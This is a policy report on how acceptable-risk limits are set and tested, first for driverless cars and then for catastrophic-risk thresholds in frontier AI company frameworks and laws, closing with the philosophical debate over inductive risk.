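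These results make it very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets. To draw a conclusion about deaths, one has to assume that deaths fall at a similar rate to injuries, which could be wrong if driverless cars make rare but unusually dangerous mistakes. Waymo carried out, or supplied the data for, all three analyses, and the Department for Transport cautions that the findings cover only one operator and no British roads.

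A count of deaths also needs a rule about which ones to include. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. A limit on all deaths in crashes involving the vehicle would include that one, although no driver in the Waymo's position could have prevented it. Excluding such cases requires somebody to assign blame, and the company has an interest in who is blamed.

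### From one hour to a whole fleet

A rate of one in ten million sounds negligible for a single trip. Someone who rode in such a car for an hour a day over 50 years would have about a 1 in 550 chance of being aboard for a fatal crash, if each crash killed one person. For a fleet, the expected number of deaths is the hourly rate times the number of vehicles times the hours each one runs:

| Fleet | Hours a year | Deaths a year at 1 in 10 million | Deaths a year at 1 in a billion |
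|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 taxis, 12 hours a day | 6.6 million | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| 100,000 taxis, 12 hours a day | 440 million | 44 | 0.4 |
| 250 million private cars, 300 hours a year | 75 billion | 7,500 | 75 |

The last row is roughly the number of cars in the EU. Nearly 20,000 people a year now die on EU roads, some in crashes that involve no car. A fleet of this size that only just met the Commission's figure would probably save thousands of lives a year, but it would still kill about 20 people a day. To hold annual deaths constant, a regulator would have to tighten the hourly limit as the fleet grew.

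Accumulation also makes a small fleet useful as a test. If a manufacturer put 1,500 taxis on the road, the EU's yearly cap for one type, and their true rate was ten times the limit, they would cause six or seven deaths in the first year. The chance of no deaths would be about one in 700, so the regulator would discover the problem quickly, while the number of deaths was still limited. If the true rate were only twice the limit, the fleet would cause about 1.3 deaths in the year instead of the 0.7 expected at the limit, and nobody could distinguish that difference from bad luck.

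### How safe the public wants the cars to be

Surveys suggest that many people would reject a driverless car that was only as safe as a human driver. In 2019 Peng Liu and colleagues published a survey in which 499 people in China judged whether particular levels of traffic risk were acceptable, some for human-driven vehicles and others for self-driving ones. From the answers, they estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them equally. Half the respondents hoped for a traffic risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

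Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found similarly high demands in three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021. They identified two causes: people trust algorithms less than humans even when the algorithms perform better, and most drivers believe they are safer than average. Those drivers would see a car that matches the average driver as less safe than driving themselves.

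British participants were less demanding. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues studied the careful and competent standard for the Department for Transport in six workshops in three places. Participants moderately supported the standard, and were more accepting when they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, and they described good driving by behaviour and seldom used statistics. A separate survey cited by the Department found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it, though the respondents were not a random sample of the public.

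Being four to five times as safe means having 75% to 80% fewer crashes. Waymo's estimated reductions in serious injuries are larger than that, although the lower end of the January range is well below 75%. No service could yet show a hundredfold reduction in deaths, and proving one for the EU's baseline would take 3 billion hours.

Survey answers are an uncertain basis for setting a limit. People struggle to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in ten million, and few of those surveyed had ridden in a driverless car. By the spring of 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, so many people do accept the cars. But passengers choose to take the risk, so their acceptance is weak evidence of what pedestrians and cyclists would accept.

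### The cost of waiting for a stricter limit

A strict limit protects people from unsafe driverless cars, but human drivers go on killing people while the cars are kept off the road. In 2017 Kalra and David Groves, also of RAND, compared two policies for the United States in hundreds of scenarios. One allowed driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, and the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. The permissive policy saved more lives in nearly every scenario, often hundreds of thousands over the following decades.

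A simplified example shows what the result depends on. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region. Cars that are 10% safer and do half the driving would save 50 lives a year. If the regulator waits ten years for cars that are 90% safer, 500 more people die during the delay. The better cars, also doing half the driving, would save 450 lives a year, 400 more than the early ones. The strict policy saves more lives overall if it brings the better cars forward by more than about 15 months.

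The disagreement is therefore largely about how a limit affects progress. Kalra and Groves expected early use to speed up improvement, because developers learn from driving on real roads. But a developer whose cars have met the limit has less reason to improve them, and a bad crash can set back the whole industry. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's permits, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors later abandoned the business. Kalra and Groves's numbers also come from a model whose assumptions about the future nobody could test in 2017.

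The Department for Transport uses the same reasoning to reject a standard above "careful and competent". It expects that requirements beyond the international rules would slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits. It adds that nobody has defined a higher standard that a developer could measure. The case for waiting is weaker for a developer like Waymo, whose large record already shows fewer injuries, than for a new developer with no record.

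### Levy and Perl's two stages

A statistical test that needed far fewer hours would make it easier to enforce a strict limit. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose one as part of a wider scheme for regulating AI. A public authority first fixes the highest acceptable failure rate, δ (a tolerance in this report's terms), and the range of disturbances the system has to withstand, ε. The developer then tests the system, which gets a certificate only if an upper bound on its failure rate does not exceed δ.

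Levy and Perl separate the stages because engineering alone cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. They compare the decision to setting a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some deaths in return for mobility. The authority would have to publish the tolerance before the test and defend it to the people the system affects. Anyone could then repeat the test and confirm or refute the certificate without access to the system's internals. This would improve on rules that let a developer both choose the criterion and judge the result.

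Levy and Perl argue that no major framework for AI currently specifies acceptable risk as a number. The EU's rules for automated vehicles come close, but their figure is only an example. Levy and Perl also describe aviation's one-in-a-billion figure as the product of decades of expert deliberation, with little hint that one step was an arbitrary division by 100.

The test works on a neural network, such as one that looks for pedestrians in camera images. It has four steps:

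1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, and make many copies with small random changes.
2. For each copy, record the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, and if they do not, rescale them and check again.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would pass a set level, which counts as a failure.

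A second method repeats this for many images of the same kind, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

Assuming that scores follow a bell curve reduces the amount of test data needed. Suppose the highest wrong score averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network fails when that score passes 0.50. That level is six standard deviations above the average, so on a bell curve the score would pass it about once in a billion times. A developer could reach this figure from a thousand altered images without seeing a failure.

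### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a car's automatic emergency brake. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours and treat it as a budget to divide among three disturbances: glare, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise in the sensor. Each disturbance uses up part of the budget according to how often it occurs and how often the system fails when it does. They give no figures, but a regulator might divide it like this:

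| Disturbance | Share of driving time | Failures allowed per billion hours of that disturbance | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Glare | 5% | 6 | 0.3 |
| Scratched lens | 0.1% | 300 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

The developer would then test the network on pedestrian images with each disturbance. If it failed at certain angles of glare, for example, the developer could retrain it on images with glare at those angles and test it again. Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept. They report no measurements from any braking system and say that a full validation would need a real system.

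The margin for sampling error makes the example impossible to carry out as described. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, as in one version of the grade test. A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 billion billion images, which would take more than 70 million years to test at a thousand images a second. With a million images, the margin is about 0.15%, over a million times the limit itself. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and may reject safe systems, but at this limit it would reject every system.

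The limit and the test also use different units. The limit is a rate per hour of driving, while the test measures the share of altered images that the network gets wrong. A camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. Missing a pedestrian in one image may not matter if the network detects the pedestrian in the next, but missing the pedestrian for two seconds could be fatal. Converting one measure into the other would require a model of how errors cluster in time.

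Their other main assumption, that scores follow a bell curve, is hardest to check for the rare events that matter most. A thousand scores can show whether the middle of the distribution looks like a bell curve, but they provide almost no information about events that happen once in a billion times. If one altered image in 100,000 makes the network fail badly, a sample of a thousand has only a 1% chance of including such an image. Levy and Perl concede that the test could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and certify an unsafe system.

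In a cited comparison with exact calculations on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the test's estimates were within 1% of the true values. This is impressive because the test took under 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours. But an error of up to 1% is ten million times larger than a limit of one in a billion, so this accuracy would suit a limit of a few per cent.

Sometimes the scores fail the bell-curve check even after rescaling, as they often did when researchers added random typing errors to language models' input. The developer may then either narrow the range of disturbances until the scores fit, marking the untested part as uncertified, or count every case, which is feasible only for small problems. Narrowing the range is risky because the certificate then covers only conditions where the scores follow a bell curve, which could exclude conditions drivers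 will meet, such as low winter sun.

The test also covers only random disturbances. It does not cover deliberate attacks, such as stickers put on a road sign to confuse the network, or conditions outside the agreed range, such as a type of vehicle the network has not encountered. Levy and Perl state both limits and recommend a monitor that brings the car to a safe stop when conditions leave the certified range.

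The choice of images leaves two further gaps. The test starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so a network that misses one pedestrian in a hundred in perfect conditions could still pass. The test in the example also uses only images with pedestrians, so it puts no limit on false alarms. A car that braked hard for every shadow would be certified, despite the risk to the driver behind.

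A regulator could adopt the first stage without this test. It could publish a tolerance, require evidence from simulation and from each part of the system before launch, and let the fleet grow only as it accumulates hours on the road. The JRC's guidance already allows manufacturers to split the overall limit into smaller ones and verify each separately, provided the failures are independent to some degree. A camera and a radar that each miss a pedestrian once in several thousand hours could together meet a limit of one miss in ten million hours, as the two hydraulic systems do, unless heavy rain blinds both at once.

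## Catastrophic risk from the most capable models: thresholds written by developers

An AI model that helped someone release a deadly virus or shut down a power grid could kill far more people than any faulty car. No regulator has set a limit on that risk comparable to aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight hours. The companies that build the most capable systems, known as *frontier* models, write their own limits. Most of these limits describe what a model can do but don't state how much risk is acceptable.

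### Limits on risk and limits on ability

A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might allow AI models to add at most 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of an attack that kills a thousand people. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards. Companies use it as a stand-in for a level of risk.

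*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains why it is appealing to use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for its risk. A company can test what its model can do, but the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society is prepared. Governments know more about these things than companies do, and there are few past incidents to learn from.

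Suppose, for example, that 20 groups a year attempt a biological attack, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of success without AI. A model could raise each group's chance to about six in 100,000 without exceeding the limit of 0.1 percentage points. If 200 groups were trying, it could raise each group's chance only to 1.5 in 100,000. A model that is within the limit with 20 groups could therefore be far over it with 200, and testing the model would not show how many groups there are.

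Koessler and colleagues still want companies to start by choosing a risk threshold. A company would then map the steps from a model's abilities to harm, and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would pass that threshold without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company can test for.

Part of their argument is that capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons share no common scale, so a company could unknowingly accept a hundred times more risk from one than from the other. They also argue that a company that has just finished an expensive model has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable, and that choosing a number beforehand makes this harder.

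The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a company that has to stay below a number has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack to a different assessor, so that none of them controls the total. They also recommend that the estimates inform decisions but not determine them. Under their proposal, a company could keep a capability threshold even after finding that it allows too much risk, because the company distrusts the estimate or values what the model can do. That flexibility is reasonable while estimates are this poor, but it means the risk threshold does little to constrain companies.

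Limits in other industries offer little guidance on what number to choose. The acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and the country. The number also depends on how many kinds of accident it covers. American rocket launches once had three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which allows about the same total risk.

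### What governments have fixed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The commitments contain no numbers, and the companies could define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways.

The European Union's AI Act sets a numerical threshold, classifying general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as posing "systemic risk" and giving their developers extra duties. This threshold only determines which models need attention, since computation is an even rougher guide to risk than ability is. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes how developers can meet those duties. Its signatories commit to specifying "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and using them to decide whether to go ahead with a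 model, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The developer chooses how much risk to accept. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code requires measurable tiers, based on capabilities and defined in advance, so that a developer can't loosen its tolerance just before a release. Statisticians take the same precaution when they register an error rate before an experiment. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that following the code is optional and that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

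California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines catastrophic risk by severity, as a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage such risks, but the law sets no maximum probability for a catastrophe and no capability threshold.

| Source | Number it fixes | What the developer chooses |
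|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | None | All thresholds, and what they measure |
| EU AI Act and code | 10²⁵ training calculations | Acceptable risk and capability tiers |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Acceptable probability and capability thresholds |

In California, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A broken promise to keep successful attacks on safeguards below 1% would be much easier to prove than a broken promise to have "appropriate" safeguards, so the fine gives developers a reason to keep their limits vague.

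### The severities that companies name

Some frameworks also define a catastrophe. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, defines it as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people would meet California's and xAI's definitions but not OpenAI's. Even these more precise frameworks are incomplete as risk thresholds, because neither company states what probability of such an event it would accept.

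Their capability thresholds differ too. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks covers a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold applies to a model that gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic once listed cyberattacks as a danger for which it had not yet defined a threshold, then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026.

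In April 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 at its High level and added safeguards. The same month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in a simulated attack on a company network, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. It restricted the model to selected organisations, though none of its published thresholds required this.

### Putting a price on cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to convert such limits into a common unit that outsiders could audit. For attacks in which AI helps a person do harm, the unit is expected harm per year. For each kind of attack,

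expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The risk estimate is the extra harm that AI causes across all kinds of attack, added up and multiplied by an exposure factor. This factor is 1 if anyone can use the model online, lower if the company restricts access, and higher if people can download the model and remove its safeguards.

The calculation starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide this among ten kinds of attack and assume how many extra attempts a model like Mythos Preview would make possible:

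| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and stolen accounts | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Seven other kinds | | | | $21.7 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

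The 60% comes from the simulated network, where Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in two. Anterola and colleagues state openly that they chose nearly all the other inputs themselves. They set the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the baseline would total $500 billion.

Anterola and colleagues compare the total with California's $1 billion limit and find it is 68 times as large. Their conclusion about public access would hold even if the baseline were much too high. If cybercrime cost only the $16.6 billion that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, the added harm would still be about $2.3 billion. But the total covers a year of mostly small frauds, while California's limit is for a single disaster. They acknowledge this mismatch and treat the $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

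A more serious weakness is that the total barely depends on the ability the test measures. By their own figures, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion, because most of the harm comes from phishing and other simple crimes. A limit of $1 billion would therefore rule out public access to much weaker models as well, and it couldn't be used to decide where to set a capability threshold.

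Other choices could raise or lower the total. The calculation counts only extra attempts and assumes that existing attacks succeed no more often than before. If AI also raised the success rate of existing ransomware attacks on large companies from 50% to 60%, that alone would add $20 billion. But a second method of estimating the success rate of such attacks, which multiplies the chances of getting through each stage, gives 8.4% instead of 60%. The total also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If that help cancelled all the added harm from phishing and other common crimes, about $18 billion would remain.

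The exposure factors decide which kinds of release pass:

| Who can use the model | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 200% | $136 billion |
| Anyone, online | 100% | $68 billion |
| Anyone, online with safety filters | 45–60% | $39 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.1–9% | $0.3 billion |
| The company's own staff | Almost none | Under $0.01 billion |

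Anterola and colleagues cite no evidence for these percentages. Vetted access passes the $1 billion test because they assumed that vetting keeps out nearly all ordinary criminals. It would fail if exposure were a little over three times higher. They recommend treating the result as a target for auditors. To stay under $1 billion, a company would have to show that its safeguards cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. This target is useful because an auditor could check how often false identities get through vetting or how often attackers defeat the filters.

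Their proposed minimum standard doesn't use the dollar figures and would require stronger safeguards as soon as a model completed the simulated attack at a rate above zero, with a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts set in advance. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for that rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would still be enough. The chance of crossing the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, it is about 10% in ten attempts and 63% in a hundred.

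### Why biology yielded no number

The same formula does not work for biological weapons. Cybercrime is common enough that researchers can use records of real attacks to correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has observed how often they are attempted, how often they succeed or how much harm each success causes. Experts can estimate these quantities, but Anterola and colleagues point out that there is no record to check the estimates against.

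How much a model helps with one stage of an attack is also a poor guide to how much it helps with the whole. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, from planning to delivery, so the chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four stages, with a 50% chance of success at the first and 5% at each of the others. The chance of completing all four is about one in 16,000. A model that made the first stage certain would raise this only to one in 8,000, while one that doubled the chances at each of the other three would raise it to one in 2,000.

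Most existing tests measure planning and written knowledge, and models already score close to the maximum on some of them. There are few good tests for the hard stages of an attack, which depend on physical materials and practical skill. The difficulty of these stages offers limited reassurance, because laboratory automation could reduce it. An attacker may also have several ways to complete a stage, which makes success more likely than it would be with any one of them alone.

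In Anthropic's trials of how much a model helps people produce a detailed plan, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just under the level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anterola and colleagues caution that the samples were small and the results had no margins of error, so nobody can tell whether the true figure is below 2.

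They therefore describe what a biological threshold would look like and what evidence is missing, mainly expert estimates of how much AI helps at each of the hard stages. Companies have acted without that evidence. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower biological threshold in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model qualified. Both companies assumed the higher risk because safety hadn't been shown, much as the algorithms return No Solution Found when they can't show that a solution is safe.

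### Five times the usual rate of progress

Companies also set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Faster progress would leave less time to prepare for every other danger, but nobody can trace a single path from it to a particular harm. The companies have therefore defined these limits by speed:

| Company and date of policy | Threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
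| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Double the rate expected without significant AI contributions, where automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling |

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's policy gave a number, about twice the rate of 2020–2024. Stelling and colleagues list the removal of this number among several changes that made the company's commitments less specific.

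Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of at least five times the trend rate of progress for at least three months, which they think all three companies already accept in effect. They show that OpenAI's version and Anthropic's can amount to the same gain. A year at double speed produces one extra year of progress, and so do three months at five times the usual speed, since (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1.

They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, and calculate

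rate = (new model's score − earlier model's score) / time between their releases

For Mythos Preview, the score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend, based on two Claude models, was about 16 points a year. Progress with Mythos Preview was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as the trend, well short of five times.

But 2.7 times the trend is faster than the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold. Anthropic's policy explains the doubling as two years' progress in one, and these figures cover little more than four months. If the pace continued, it would add an extra year's progress after about seven months, but it would never cross the proposed threshold. Progress at four times the trend wouldn't cross it either, though it would bring six extra years of progress in two years. The two rules are equivalent only if the acceleration is brief and steep. A common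 minimum that included Anthropic's concern would have to limit the accumulated gain as well as the speed.

The test can also be late, because it compares finished models and so registers an acceleration only after the work that caused it. It doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration either, since a company that bought far more computers would get the same result. Anterola and colleagues argue that a sudden acceleration deserves a response whatever its cause, because the other risks would grow faster too.

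### Anthropic's reading of its own limits

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, covers a doubling that the company can "observe or expect". A forecast could therefore meet this condition before any finished model showed the acceleration.

Including expectations makes sense for a danger that could arrive quickly, but an outsider can check a test score far more easily than an expectation. Expectations would not count under the test based on finished models.

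Anthropic's upper biological threshold was also open to interpretation. It applies to a model that can "significantly help" skilled teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that, read literally, this wording already described Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models. It concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because that reading didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording.

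That reading is defensible, but the company departed from the plain wording of its own rule after seeing that its model satisfied it. Setting a limit in advance is supposed to prevent this. A numerical threshold would have left less room for it, but still some, because somebody has to choose the test and decide whether the result is reliable.

### Measuring a model against its rivals

Many frameworks limit only a model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what already exists. As with Fable's filters, withholding what criminals can already get elsewhere prevents little harm. Koessler and colleagues consider limiting marginal risk sensible for dangers that predate AI, such as cyberattacks, as long as companies state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

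How much risk a new model is judged to add depends on what it is compared with. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that doesn't change as new models come out. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a capability that a rival already offers doesn't count. Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. The previous version did not allow this.

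A baseline that includes rivals' models tends to rise over time. Suppose each new model is allowed to add up to 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, measured against the models already in use. If ten models in a row each add the full amount, the chance rises by one percentage point even though every company has kept to its limit. The problem gets worse if companies also count models they merely expect rivals to release. Two companies could then each expect the other to release a dangerous model soon, treat their own added risk as close to zero, and both go ahead.

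The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage if less careful ones continue. An earlier Anthropic policy tried to address both concerns. If a competitor released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might weaken its own safeguards, but it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. This approach at least takes the overall risk into account, although the safeguards would still be weaker in the meantime.

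Although marginal risk is a fair measure of how much one company's restraint would achieve, it doesn't reliably show whether society faces too much risk, because total risk can keep rising while each addition stays small. Limiting the total requires a fixed baseline and somebody with authority over all the companies, which no single developer has.

### Who experts think should decide

In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society about such limits. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part, though not all of them answered every question. The experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

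| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Of the 98 statements in the survey, the experts most firmly rejected the one that would leave thresholds to companies alone, yet companies still choose most of the important thresholds. The experts wanted input from companies (1.12), the people most affected (1.04) and, less strongly, the general public (0.66). They worried about conflicts of interest (1.54) and about companies playing down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44).

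Respondents agreed much less on how to justify a number. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6 as a basis for risk thresholds, while the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, scored −0.02. The proposal to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, scored 0.70 among respondents outside the private sector and −0.08 among those in it. The sample came largely from a network of policy experts run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea.

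### How companies justify their numbers

Stelling and colleagues rated the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and half the companies scored below about 18%. The scores for choosing and justifying a tolerance were lower still:

| Criterion | Scores |
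|---|---|
| Describes a tolerance in words | Meta 75%; OpenAI and xAI 50%; five companies 25%; four companies 10% |
| Gives a probability for a described scenario | Meta, OpenAI and Magic 10%; the rest 0% |
| States a tolerance fully in numbers, as probability times severity | All 0% |
| Consults the public or seeks regulators' guidance | Google DeepMind 10%; the rest 0% |
| Justifies departures from other industries' norms | All 0% |

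Even Google DeepMind's 10% score was for mentioning that it drew on relevant research and information from industry forums, not for consulting the public.

A score of 0% means that the published framework contains no such commitment, though the company may do more in private. The raters work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Some of the frameworks have since changed. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy and moved away from its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. But almost every company scored zero for consultation and justification, so those results don't depend on fine judgements about any one company.

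Some of the low scores reflect technical difficulty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the gap between AI companies' practice and established risk management to a lack of scientific agreement, and part to companies not applying methods that experts already agree on. The lack of public consultation belongs largely in the second group. America's nuclear regulator consulted the public on its safety goals in the early 1980s, and Britain has done so for self-driving cars. A developer could ask people whether 50 deaths or several thousand should count as a catastrophe, and how small the chance of one should be, long before anyone can calculate that chance for a particular model.

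## Is choosing the limit a moral judgement, and whose?

If experts could work out from evidence alone how small the chance of a catastrophe should be, there would be little point in asking the public. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1950s about whether evidence can settle questions of this kind. Their debate began with scientists, and with how strong the evidence must be before somebody relies on it. That threshold corresponds to the failure probability for a machine.

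### How sure is sure enough

Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison needs much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a death is much worse than a broken buckle, and the scientist can't learn how much worse from the measurements.

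Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner applied it to statistical significance levels, and quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about 5%, 1% or 0.3%. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

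With a safety constraint, the hypothesis is that the model stays within its tolerance, and δ sets how strong the evidence must be. If Rudner is right, statistical skill alone cannot determine δ. Deriving δ from the ratio of harm to benefit still requires someone to judge how bad the harm is.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A physician wants it for children and a veterinarian wants it for pet monkeys. The same probability that the batch is safe could be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children, so a scientist who declares it safe or unsafe will fail one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everybody would deny the veterinarian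 a vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report the probability and each user weigh it against what is at stake.

Rudner had anticipated this proposal and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to assign such probabilities, and that physics textbooks state their laws without attaching any. Still, a physician can do more with "99%" than with "safe", even if both rest on fallible judgements.

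Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments. She argues that these scientists have to make value judgements for practical reasons, even when they do more than accept or reject a hypothesis.

### Judgements that come before the probability

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) replies to Jeffrey that scientists make choices that might be wrong before a user receives a probability, and that the user usually never hears of those choices. Douglas's example is research on dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants.

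In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of liver tumours in rats that they had given dioxin for two years. A pathologist re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three tumour counts differed. The seven pathologists could not agree on the unclear cases and settled them by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

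A pathologist who counts borderline growths as harmless makes needless regulation less likely but may leave the public exposed, while one who counts them as cancer takes the opposite risk. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would normally keep these concerns from influencing their diagnoses, but at the higher doses the livers showed other signs of poisoning, so the pathologists could tell which rats had received those doses.

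The size of the study involved a similar choice. Each dose group had 50 female rats. If the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, there was about a 60% chance that none of the 50 would get an extra tumour. Because each dose was ten times the one below, missing an effect could set the supposedly safe dose at least ten times too high. More rats would have reduced both kinds of error, but a study with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

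Douglas allows values only an indirect role. They may affect how much evidence a scientist asks for but don't count as evidence themselves. A pathologist may treat an unclear slide cautiously because missing a cancer would be worse than raising a false alarm, but she must not diagnose a tumour because she dislikes the paper industry.

Some specialists, including Brian MacGillivray, reject the argument from inductive risk as applied to risk assessment. In their reply to him, *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) concede that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument, but maintain that scientific work involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

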